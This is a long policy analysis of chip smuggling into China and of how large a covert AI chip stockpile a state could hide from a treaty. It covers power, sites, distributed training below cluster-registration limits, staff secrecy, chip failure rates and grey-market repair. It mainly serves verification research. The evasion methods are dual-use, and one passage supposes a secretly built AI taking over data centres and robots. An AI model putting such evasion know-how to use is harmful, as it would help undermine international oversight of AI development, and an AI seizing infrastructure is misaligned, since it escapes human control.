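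The same 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair relative to Nvidia's worldwide sales, but it understates what the chips mean for China, where they are a larger share of a much smaller total.

Smuggled chips are such a small share of the world's stock that they are also hard to find by subtracting the chips accounted for elsewhere from the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its count of Oracle's chips, which lowered its world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That correction was about 1.5 times its median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

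### New evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI's estimate covers smuggling through the end of 2025, but information about that period is still coming out. The EarthMade indictment, for example, came too late for Epoch AI's list. Its $300 million of alleged sales would add roughly 8,600 chips at $35,000 each. The model already allows for undiscovered smuggling, which may include EarthMade's, so it would be wrong to multiply these chips by four and add 34,000 to the estimate. As investigators work through the old cases, the detection rate for 2024 and 2025 should rise, and the estimated total may hardly change.

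A much larger claim is harder to fit into the model. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's whole list. If the two didn't overlap, the known cases would total about 400,000 chips, close to the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for all smuggling, found and unfound. Either investigators would have found nearly all the smuggled chips, or the true total would be much higher than the estimate. But the claim comes from two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, and nobody has said how many of these chips were also part of Megaspeed's purchases. Some may have arrived in 2026. Megaspeed denies smuggling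 any chips.

Nvidia, however, says it found Megaspeed's missing chips in storage, and Jensen Huang now says the company "counted every one". Megaspeed accounts for almost 30% of the discounted list in the rough sum above, so if Nvidia is right, the case-based estimate should fall by about that much.

According to Grunewald, the company that allegedly received the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Running all the servers would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is hard to believe that one little-known company was using that much of it, which makes the upper half of Epoch AI's range for this case more likely.

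Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar share, 52%.

Trade statistics provide the most useful new evidence because they don't depend on a detection rate or on what dealers tell reporters. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this pattern if smugglers lied to Malaysian customs about what they were sending or where, but told Chinese customs the truth. They would have little reason to lie in China, where selling the chips is legal.

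Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons. One country may record where goods were made and another the last port they left, so China can list a server shipped from Malaysia through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia even though Malaysia never listed it as an export to China. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. Still, the $3.2 billion gap is about 240 times the value of the 50 shipments in C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026), which covered a longer period and three transit countries.

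At $35,000 a chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 chips, a fifth of Epoch AI's median for the same two years. For the median to be right, the other 375,000 chips must have come through countries such as Thailand and Singapore, or entered China under false descriptions that the comparison would miss. Both are plausible, since the Super Micro servers allegedly left Thailand in unmarked boxes. If similar comparisons for the other transit countries found only small gaps, the lower half of Epoch AI's range would be more plausible.

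## How large a secret stockpile a state could build

Smuggling totals are a poor guide to how many chips a state could hide from its treaty partners. Companies, universities and laboratories probably bought most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate from dealers and put them to use. No public evidence suggests that the Chinese government keeps them in reserve. To stockpile them, it would have to buy or seize them from many owners, whose staff and customers would notice the missing machines.

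A state can also hide chips that its firms bought legally or made themselves. If a treaty required China to list its AI chips, the government could leave some of these out. By Epoch AI's figures, China's legally bought and domestically made chips came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly twice the smuggled total. A secret stockpile could therefore be much smaller or much larger than the smuggling estimates.

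### What a cheating state would have to manage

Suppose a state signs a treaty that limits AI and plans to break it in secret. Its partners have reason to worry if all of the following are true:

- The state can obtain a large number of chips that the treaty's records do not cover.
- It can house and power them without other governments noticing.
- The people who build and run the project keep quiet.
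- The chips are enough to achieve something that other states would fear.

Each of these claims is plausible alone, but they are in tension. A larger stockpile can do more but is harder to hide. Splitting it among many small sites makes its electricity use less conspicuous, but more people then know about it. Even if each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true.

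### Published estimates

The most detailed estimate accompanies *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and nobody builds superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

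*Covert AI Projects*, one of the scenario's supplements, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both countries do their part competently. This is the supplement's main result, as quoted by a reader in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*.

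In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch where China cheats, its project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. The same reader gives the median estimate as 1.5 million. According to a reply, this estimate doesn't account for detection, which may be why the scenario uses a lower number.

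Aaron Scher works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty, but warns that nobody knows.

The two ranges are closer than they look because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. Scher's range is 0.05% to 2.3% of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's percentages would give 22,000 to 308,000 H100-equivalents for the same stock.

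Both groups are campaigning for an agreement, so they have some reason to hope that any cheating would be on a small scale. Nobody has tested either estimate against a real inspection system. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) acknowledges that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

The supplement's interval is a share of the world's chips, not just China's. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a few passages of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan would find 98.5% of existing chips, but then describes China as hiding 1.5% of its own. China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, according to ChinaTalk. If that were still true in 2029, China would have 25 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of those would be 375,000. The top of the supplement's interval,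 2.8 million, would be 11% of China's total.

### Obtaining chips outside the records

A state can withhold a given number of chips more easily if it has more of them. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory at the end of 2025, so hiding 500,000 would have meant withholding more than a quarter, and its cloud companies would have struggled to explain where the missing capacity had gone. Out of a total of 25 million, the same stockpile would be 2%, which a government might be able to blame on broken chips and accounting errors.

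Fast growth also makes the last year before a deal very valuable to a state building a secret stockpile. The world's stock would have to roughly double each year to rise from 22 million to 200 million in three years, so about half of the world's computing power at the start of the deal would be in chips less than a year old. A state that started diverting chips only in that final year could still draw from about half of the world's supply. Money would not be a major obstacle, since 500,000 H100s at $35,000 each would cost $17.5 billion.

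However, Astral Codex Ten argues that most chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centres the size of small cities, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

But customer records help most when the seller is in the country doing the checking. American officials can ask Nvidia what it sold, but for Huawei's sales they would depend on China. Domestic chips are therefore the easiest for China to leave out, though it may not have enough of them for a large secret stockpile. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Suppose Nvidia made 100 million H100-equivalents from 2026 to 2028 and Huawei made 2% as much. Huawei's total would be 2 million, and the government would have to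 hide a quarter of it to reach 500,000. If China could buy few foreign chips in those years, it would also have far fewer than 25 million chips among which to hide them.

A state could try pooling gaming graphics cards, which a treaty might not count as AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone collecting them on a large scale.

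### Housing and powering the chips

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. Half a million of them would need 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station unit produces. A single site of that size would be very hard to disguise. The state could instead build 100 sites with 5,000 chips each, and each site would need only 7 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart, who assume slightly less power per chip, compare the power use of a site like this to that of about 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide one if it already had the chips.

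The calculation depends heavily on the type of chip. The table shows what a state would need to reach 500,000 H100-equivalents, using rough assumptions for the power needs of the H20 and B200.

| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Chips needed | Kilowatts per chip | Total power | Sites of 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 3.3 million | 0.8 | 2,700 MW | 667 |
| H100 | 1 | 500,000 | 1.4 | 700 MW | 100 |
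| B200 | 2.5 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 400 MW | 40 |

The H20s that China bought legally would make a poor secret stockpile, because it imported fewer than half the number needed (see table) and running even those would take more than a gigawatt. A stockpile of B200s would need 40 sites of 10 megawatts each.

Later chips should need even less power for the same computation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips from 2028 would deliver the same computing power for about 40 megawatts. The improvement from the H100 to the B200 in the table is slower, a factor of 1.75 in about two years, and at that pace the total in 2028 would be nearer 130 megawatts. Either load could be spread across a handful of ordinary industrial buildings.

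A government could hide AI chips in many places. Scher and Thiergart count about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and more than four-fifths of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI, so a building full of servers and cooling equipment is not suspicious in itself. Naval reactors produce tens of megawatts or more, and the US Navy alone has at least 100. A steelworks already draws enough power to hide a data centre's consumption. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts the Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, according to an essay by Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI.

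Satellite imagery is one way to look for secret data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers the giant, energy-intensive sites where companies train their leading models. Images are much less useful for finding a 7-megawatt site among thousands of warehouses and factories, especially if the chips are installed in an old building.

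Splitting the chips between sites makes training technically harder, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites then combine their changes. Doing this less often saves bandwidth but makes training somewhat less efficient. By 2024, Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres connected by its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart argue that even if 20 sites of 5,000 chips cost 30% more than one site of 100,000, a state determined to cheat could easily afford it.

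MIRI has studied a more extreme version, in which a cheat links thousands of small clusters over ordinary internet connections. Its proposed treaty would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so a cheat might keep each cluster below that limit. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a MIRI simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to estimate how well this would work. The scheme worked well enough in simulation that MIRI changed the draft treaty to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this change nearly doubles the cost of cheating and means a cheat would need five times as many clusters.

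Hiding 500,000 H100s in clusters of 16 would take more than 31,000 locations. A private group might have to spread its chips this widely, because its government could inspect any larger site. A state that was cheating could use far fewer locations and rely on keeping inspectors away from them.

### Keeping the people involved silent

If each of 100 sites needed 30 technicians, guards and managers, 3,000 people would know that something was there, as would some electricians, network engineers and suppliers. If the chips were split into clusters of 16, technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that none of these people would report what they saw, and its treaty would offer rewards and protection to those who did.

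Researchers are fewer and better known. Scher guesses that without the top 500 researchers, progress in AI algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. A serious covert project would want some of these people, and foreign intelligence agencies could notice if they stopped publishing and changed jobs at the same time. This method of detection becomes less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because a state could then run a good project with fewer people, and the AI systems would not leave the same public signs.

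Large secret programmes have lasted for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Most of them never told a foreign government anything. Western governments had suspicions, but learned how large the programme was only after one senior scientist defected in 1989.

### What a hidden stockpile could train

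A smaller stockpile of 100,000 H100s could still carry out a very large training run. MIRI puts the speed of 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion each. The chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

- At peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- At 40% utilisation, a realistic figure for a large run, they perform about 4 × 10¹⁹.
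- Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this adds up to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about 17 times the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, by outside estimates, and roughly two-thirds of the usual estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Leading labs now seldom publish their training compute, but their hardware gives some idea of how far ahead they are. xAI could have done the same run in about 15 days with the 660,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025.

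A state with 100,000 hidden H100s could therefore train a model on roughly the scale of the best models of 2025, and it would need fewer chips to do as well as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. By that estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

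The scenario's 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, but building superintelligence might take far more. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader notes that the fictional company in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, used 4 × 10²⁸ operations to produce its most advanced model. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100s would take 6.4 years to perform that many operations. Because the 4 × 10²⁸ figure is fictional, it indicates only the scale the forecasters had in mind.

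### Why it might take more than a decade

A cheating state would presumably want an AI that gave it a decisive advantage over everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than ten years to build one. One reader of the scenario was baffled that it would take so long, since the companies in the scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins.

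The answer is mainly that it has far fewer chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* sets out a model of what happens when a project loses nine-tenths of its computing power. The model tracks the project's effective training compute, E, which is all the training it has done, adjusted for the quality of its software. E grows each year by T × S. T is the number of operations the project spends on training that year, and S is how much each operation achieves with current software. The rate of progress is this growth relative to what the project already has:

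g = T × S / E

Cutting the chips tenfold cuts T tenfold, so progress immediately slows tenfold. But the project keeps its existing models and continues to improve its software. S then grows faster than E, and progress partly recovers until S and E grow at the same rate.

Software improves more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose the cut reduces research effort by a factor r. Suppose also that new ideas get harder to find as software improves, to a degree measured by β. To reach any given level of capability with fewer chips, the smaller project needs better software than the larger one did, and better software is harder to discover. The overall slowdown, N, comes out as:

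N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If r is 4 and β is 1, for example, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and N would equal r. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, N would approach ten.

Simulations with a range of inputs gave a median slowdown of 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. Another important input, how much research depends on chips for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The model may also slightly overstate the smaller project's progress, because it treats all training as one continuous run with no restarts from scratch.

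A hidden project would probably have less than a tenth of a leading company's chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development. Suppose the leading company has a fifth of that half, or 20 million, and that the slowdown multiplies by six for every tenfold cut. A year of that company's work would then take a hidden project this long:

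| Hidden stockpile (H100-equivalents) | Fraction of the leader's computing power | Years at the median slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1/100 | 36 | 12–64 |
| 500,000 | 1/40 | 18 | 7–28 |
| 1.5 million | 1/13 | 7.5 | 4–10 |
| 2.8 million | 1/7 | 4.6 | 3–6 |

These numbers are rough because the relationship may not hold for cuts much larger than tenfold. "More than a decade" fairly summarizes the middle of the range for 500,000 H100-equivalents. With 2.8 million, which is within the AI Futures Project's interval for what China could hide, the project would take less than five years.

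When the deal begins matters as much as the size of the stockpile. If the leading company were three years from superintelligence at that point, all the times in the table would triple. A reply in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* likewise describes covert projects as much more worrying if the deal starts when AI is already doing most AI research.

### Leaked algorithms and stolen models

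The table assumes that a hidden project has to discover its own software. Plan A would make all AI research public, so the project could copy everyone else's discoveries. With the same software and one-fortieth of the computing power, it would have about one-fortieth of the leader's effective training compute. Software is currently improving perhaps tenfold each year, according to the same slowdown analysis. At that pace, a project that copied everything would reach each level about 1.6 years after the leader, instead of taking 18 years to do one year's work.

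To keep covert projects behind, the AI Futures Project proposes slowing algorithmic discovery and letting AI improve mainly through larger numbers of monitored chips. A reply in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* states, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A covert project that only copies algorithms will stay behind as long as the monitored companies keep adding chips. But the plan also has those companies pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems match the most gifted humans. A covert project could continue during the pause and overtake them.

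Some advances are also hard to copy from a published paper. The AI Futures Project's examples are software designed together with a particular chip and huge collections of training exercises. A covert project would have to recreate these itself.

Analysts disagree about how much a small project could discover for itself. One defender of the scenario says that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having large amounts of computing power. Scher points to early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. These views could both be partly right if researchers can often find an idea with little computing power but need a large training run to learn whether it works at scale. A project with 100,000 H100s could find ideas and also test them at scale.

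Researchers measure algorithmic advances by their compute-equivalent gain. A gain of two means that an algorithm achieves the same result with half the computing power. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that labs often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. If a hidden project made a tenfold discovery and kept it secret, its 500,000 chips would do the work of 5 million. It would still need further gains to match a company with 20 million chips, which would be making its own discoveries.

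A wholly new AI design, perhaps closer to the human brain, could make these calculations wrong. One reader estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a single H100. If software were that efficient, 500,000 chips could run 500,000 human-level minds. In reply to a similar worry, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that such sudden leaps have rarely been made with far less computing power than the leaders have. That is reasonable evidence that a leap is unlikely in any given year, but weaker evidence that none will happen during a treaty that has to last for decades.

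Theft might help a cheating state more than its own research would. If spies copied the weights of a leading model, the numbers that store what it has learned, the state's project would start at the leader's level and could use its chips to advance from there. It could also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Larsen lists both as open problems. The scenario assumes that by January 2030 the countries involved are confident they can prevent theft, and Larsen says they could stay paused for longer if they lacked that confidence. The argument depends on the countries eventually being able to agree whether theft is possible.

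### Whether anyone would find out

A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70% in a world where the great powers have destroyed their own most advanced chipmaking machines. The critic argues that governments willing to go that far would probably bomb a secret project if they found one, and that this threat would deter both the United States and China from starting one. The critic also doubts that anyone else could hide 100,000 chips.

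The 70% is a guess, but a slow project does give spies more time to find it. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 41% chance of finding it within five years and a 72% chance within twelve. A large stockpile could therefore let a state finish before discovery became likely, unless the extra chips made the project easier to find.

Another participant thinks that fear of AI would not stop states from cheating. Wherever a treaty sets the limit, each country can gain an advantage by having a slightly more powerful AI than the treaty allows. If both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. The critic replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

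Evidence of a secret stockpile may also fall short of proving a violation. The AI Futures Project's interval covers what China could hide without leaving unambiguous evidence, so the United States might strongly suspect a stockpile well within that range. Algorism's essay notes that somebody would have to decide whether a gap in the count was an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. Officials who wanted the treaty to survive might prefer to treat it as an error.

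The value of a hidden stockpile also depends on what the treaty lets everyone else do. One reply to the critic is that 100,000 secret chips would bring little advantage under Plan A, because the monitored companies would have thousands of times as many. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, the same 100,000 might be the most powerful collection anywhere. After ten years of work on algorithms, the hidden project might be only a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few years of that. The critic thinks Plan A is riskier, because a superior AI built in secret could take over huge data centres and millions of robots that already existed. In the dismantled world, it would have to build them first, in view of governments looking for such construction.

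## How long hidden chips stay useful

A hidden stockpile shrinks if its owner cannot replace the chips that fail, so a cheating state may have limited time to use it. The critic of Plan A who doubted that smaller actors could hide 100,000 chips also believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. At that rate, a state that hid its chips in 2029 would lose most of them by the mid-2030s, long before a slow covert project could finish. Scher also expects hidden chips to burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

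A chip's useful life can end in three ways. The chip can break, it can cost more to run than its work is worth, or it can stop giving its owner an advantage because everyone else has far more computing power. Investors argue mainly about whether older chips are worth the cost of running them, while treaty partners would care more about when hidden chips break or stop giving an advantage.

### Where the 9% failure rate comes from

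The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly. Hardware caused about 78% of the unexpected stops, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The chips worked in step, so a fault in any one could halt the rest.

Meta blamed 148 of the stops on faulty chips and 72 on the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Those two numbers give a yearly rate:

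- 148 + 72 = 220 faults.
- 220 faults among 16,384 chips is 1.34% in 54 days.
- A year is 6.76 times as long, so the yearly rate is about 9.1%.

Meta's figures are slightly inconsistent. The company attributes 30.1% of the unexpected stops to faulty chips, which would mean 126 stops and a yearly failure rate nearer 8%.

If a holder loses a fraction *f* of its chips each year and replaces none, then N₀ chips shrink after *t* years to:

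N = N₀ × (1 − f)^t

With 500,000 chips and a loss of 9% a year, 0.91⁵ is 0.624, so about 312,000 chips remain after five years.

However, Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta counted interruptions, not chips it had to replace. An H100 can recover from many memory faults because it has spare rows of memory and can swap one in for the bad row at the next reset. The fault stops the whole training run, but the chip is usable again after the reset.

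A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Corrupted data interrupted the job 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers.

That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 10.5 a year per 100 chips at eight chips to a server. Faulty processors and high-bandwidth memory caused 30% of them. That is about 3 a year per 100 chips, a third of the Llama 3 rate. The improvement came partly from fixing specific faults and partly from quickly isolating malfunctioning chips. Some of the chips that Meta isolated may have been beyond repair, so the lower interruption rate does not prove that it lost fewer chips.

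### Chips that operators had to replace

Replacement records come closer to measuring how many chips a hidden holder would lose. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, but the operators replaced only four of the chips, all because they would not start up. Two H100s needed replacing after memory faults that their spare memory rows could not fix.

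This works out to yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. Both rates are based on very few replacements. If failures are random, the two H100 replacements are compatible with a true yearly rate from 0.1% to 3%.

Delta's chips also ran under fairly mild conditions. Liquid cooling kept their average temperature at or below 40°C, and they were in use only 41% to 51% of the time. The replacement figures leave out the early testing period, when operators swapped faulty hardware and errors were about ten times as frequent. A state running its chips day and night in a converted warehouse should expect to lose more of them.

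Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used its chips more heavily. According to Zeoli, it ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct. Total losses were presumably higher, because chips also fail in other ways.

The Titan supercomputer, which used much older Nvidia chips, had a worse record. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses first failures among Titan's 19,319 chips. Double-bit errors affected 3,093 chips, and another 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the machine. These failures affected 22% of the chips over a period that *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) puts at more than six years. Some chips arrived partway through that period, so the failure rate per year of use was higher than a simple average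 suggests.

About 16% of Titan's chips had a double-bit error, 40 times the share in Oak Ridge's V100 machine, so one generation's failure rate is a poor guide to the next. Titan's old and new batches also seem to have failed differently, so a state that bought its whole stockpile in a rush could end up with tens of thousands of chips that share a defect.

### Do most chips break within five years?

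The table applies the decay formula to a stockpile of 500,000 chips, with no repairs or replacements.

| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100 replacements at Delta | 490,000 | 480,000 |
| 0.8% | H100 replacements at Delta | 480,000 | 461,000 |
| 3% | Top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s | 429,000 | 369,000 |
| 9% | Llama 3 faults, if each one destroyed a chip | 312,000 | 195,000 |
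| 13% | Half the chips breaking within five years | 250,000 | 125,000 |

Most chips would break within five years only if about 13% of those still working failed each year. That is 16 times the replacement rate for Delta's H100s and higher than even the rate from the Llama 3 run, which counts every fault as a dead chip. The five-year claim is probably wrong for chips in a well-run data centre.

*The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) gives an even shorter estimate, saying that heat, constant use and poor maintenance wear out data centre chips in one to three years. Zeoli traces this claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that the company's own AI chips are still fully used after seven or eight years.

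The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but hardware tends to follow a "bathtub curve", with many failures at first, few for a long time, and more again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend after the testing period, but two and a half years may be too short for wear to show. If wear starts in year seven, the ten-year column is too optimistic.

Cloud companies' retirement dates show that some older chips last eight or nine years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after about nine years, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli says chip failure wasn't the reason in either case. But the dates don't show what fraction of a sealed stockpile would last that long, because a cloud company can replace failed chips along the way and may have bought many of its chips years after the model's launch.

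### Repairs without the manufacturer

A state hiding its chips cannot return failed ones under warranty, because their serial numbers might expose the stockpile. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware in its AI systems failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. IBM's rate is far above Delta's replacement rate, presumably because it covers many kinds of equipment and includes faults that technicians could fix. An owner without a vendor would have to repair the machines itself or do without them.

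Cables, drives and ordinary memory are easy to buy without attracting attention. Parts made for one model of AI server are harder to get, though a technician can strip them from failed machines. A careful hoarder would also set aside some working chips as spares. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on Delta's 608 H100s and found that it needed 31 spare chips, about 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. For a stockpile of 500,000 chips, 5% would be 25,000.

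Software needs maintenance too. In Meta's later job, a bug in the firmware, the software built into a device, made some storage drives read-only. Cui and colleagues think better drivers, the software that lets a computer control the chip, helped make Delta's H100s more reliable than its A100s in several respects. A state could probably get firmware and driver updates through a company that openly owns the same chip model, unless the manufacturer tied each update to a registered chip.

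Nvidia eventually ends official support for its chips, whoever owns them. CUDA 13.0, the August 2025 version of the software that programmers use to run Nvidia's chips, dropped support for the V100's generation eight years after its launch. Owners can still run those chips with older versions of CUDA, but they have to adapt newer AI software to do so.

China already has a trade in repairing chips that Nvidia will not service. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen small companies offered repairs in July 2025 (BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025)). The companies worked mostly on H100s and A100s. One firm repaired up to 500 chips a month and had 256 servers for testing them, according to The Decoder. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price.

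If a stockpile of 500,000 chips lost 0.8% a year, about 330 chips would fail each month, which the larger firm could handle alone. At 9% a year, 3,750 would fail each month, and handling them would take seven or eight firms of that size. Nobody has published the share of repairs that succeed. A state using commercial workshops would also have to trust more people with its secret.

The repair trade also suggests that chips in China fail more often than Delta's. The two firms' combined capacity was 8,400 chips a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, smugglers had brought in roughly 300,000 chips by then, so the two firms could repair almost 3% of that number each year. If all dozen firms averaged 350 repairs a month, the figure would be about 17%. Both percentages overstate the failure rate across China, because the firms also repair chips that China bought legally, and "up to 500" is a maximum. Even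 so, a failure rate of several percent a year is plausible for chips that, according to industry sources, have often run nonstop for years.

A covert project also loses time to breakdowns. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta report a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes about 10 minutes, leaving 8 minutes, or 44% of the time, for training. They raised this share to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that each train a copy of the model, so that a fault stops only one group. A covert project spread over many sites would probably divide its work this way anyway, and it could learn the method from Meta's published account.

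### Chips kept in storage

A state could also leave its chips switched off until it needed them. They would use no power and need few staff, so they would be easier to hide than a working data centre. The failure studies above all cover chips in use, so they can't be used to estimate a loss rate for stored chips.

Storage probably does little damage to chips. Heat wears out electronics, and repeated warming and cooling can loosen the contacts between a chip and its server. A chip on a shelf avoids both, although damp air can corrode its contacts and some server parts age even when idle. Huawei was still building AI chips in 2026 with memory it had bought by the end of 2024, which is modest evidence that components survive storage for a while.

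The greater danger may come when the owner switches the chips on. Delta had its highest error rate during early testing, and its operators replaced faulty hardware before normal service began. A state that put untested servers straight into storage would discover the faulty ones years later, with no supplier to replace them. It could test every server before storing it, but it would need a site with the power to run them.

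Chips become outdated even in storage. A state that stored H100s for five years would have nearly new chips of an old design, and would have given up five years of computing with them.

### The dispute over three years or six

In their accounts, companies depreciate a chip by spreading its price over the years they expect to use it. A $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. According to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates*, Alphabet and Microsoft raised their estimates from three years in 2020 to six, and Meta from as little as three to 5.5. Amazon had reached six by 2024 but cut its estimate to five for some equipment in 2025.

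Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks two or three years is more realistic. He estimates that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. An analyst in Fortune (2025) put a chip's economic life at one or two years now that Nvidia releases a new generation every year. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long they actually run them.

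Rental prices support parts of both arguments. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. An owner who expected the first year's income to continue would have earned far less than planned. Prices then rose again as demand exceeded supply, and the short-term rate was $2.75 an hour in September 2026.

The A100 has a longer rental history. Amazon's cloud business rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for $1.02 to $1.58 by 2026. Zeoli puts the cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data-centre space. If rents keep falling by 18% a year, their average rate so far, they will reach that cost in another five to seven years, when the A100 will be 11 to 13 years old.

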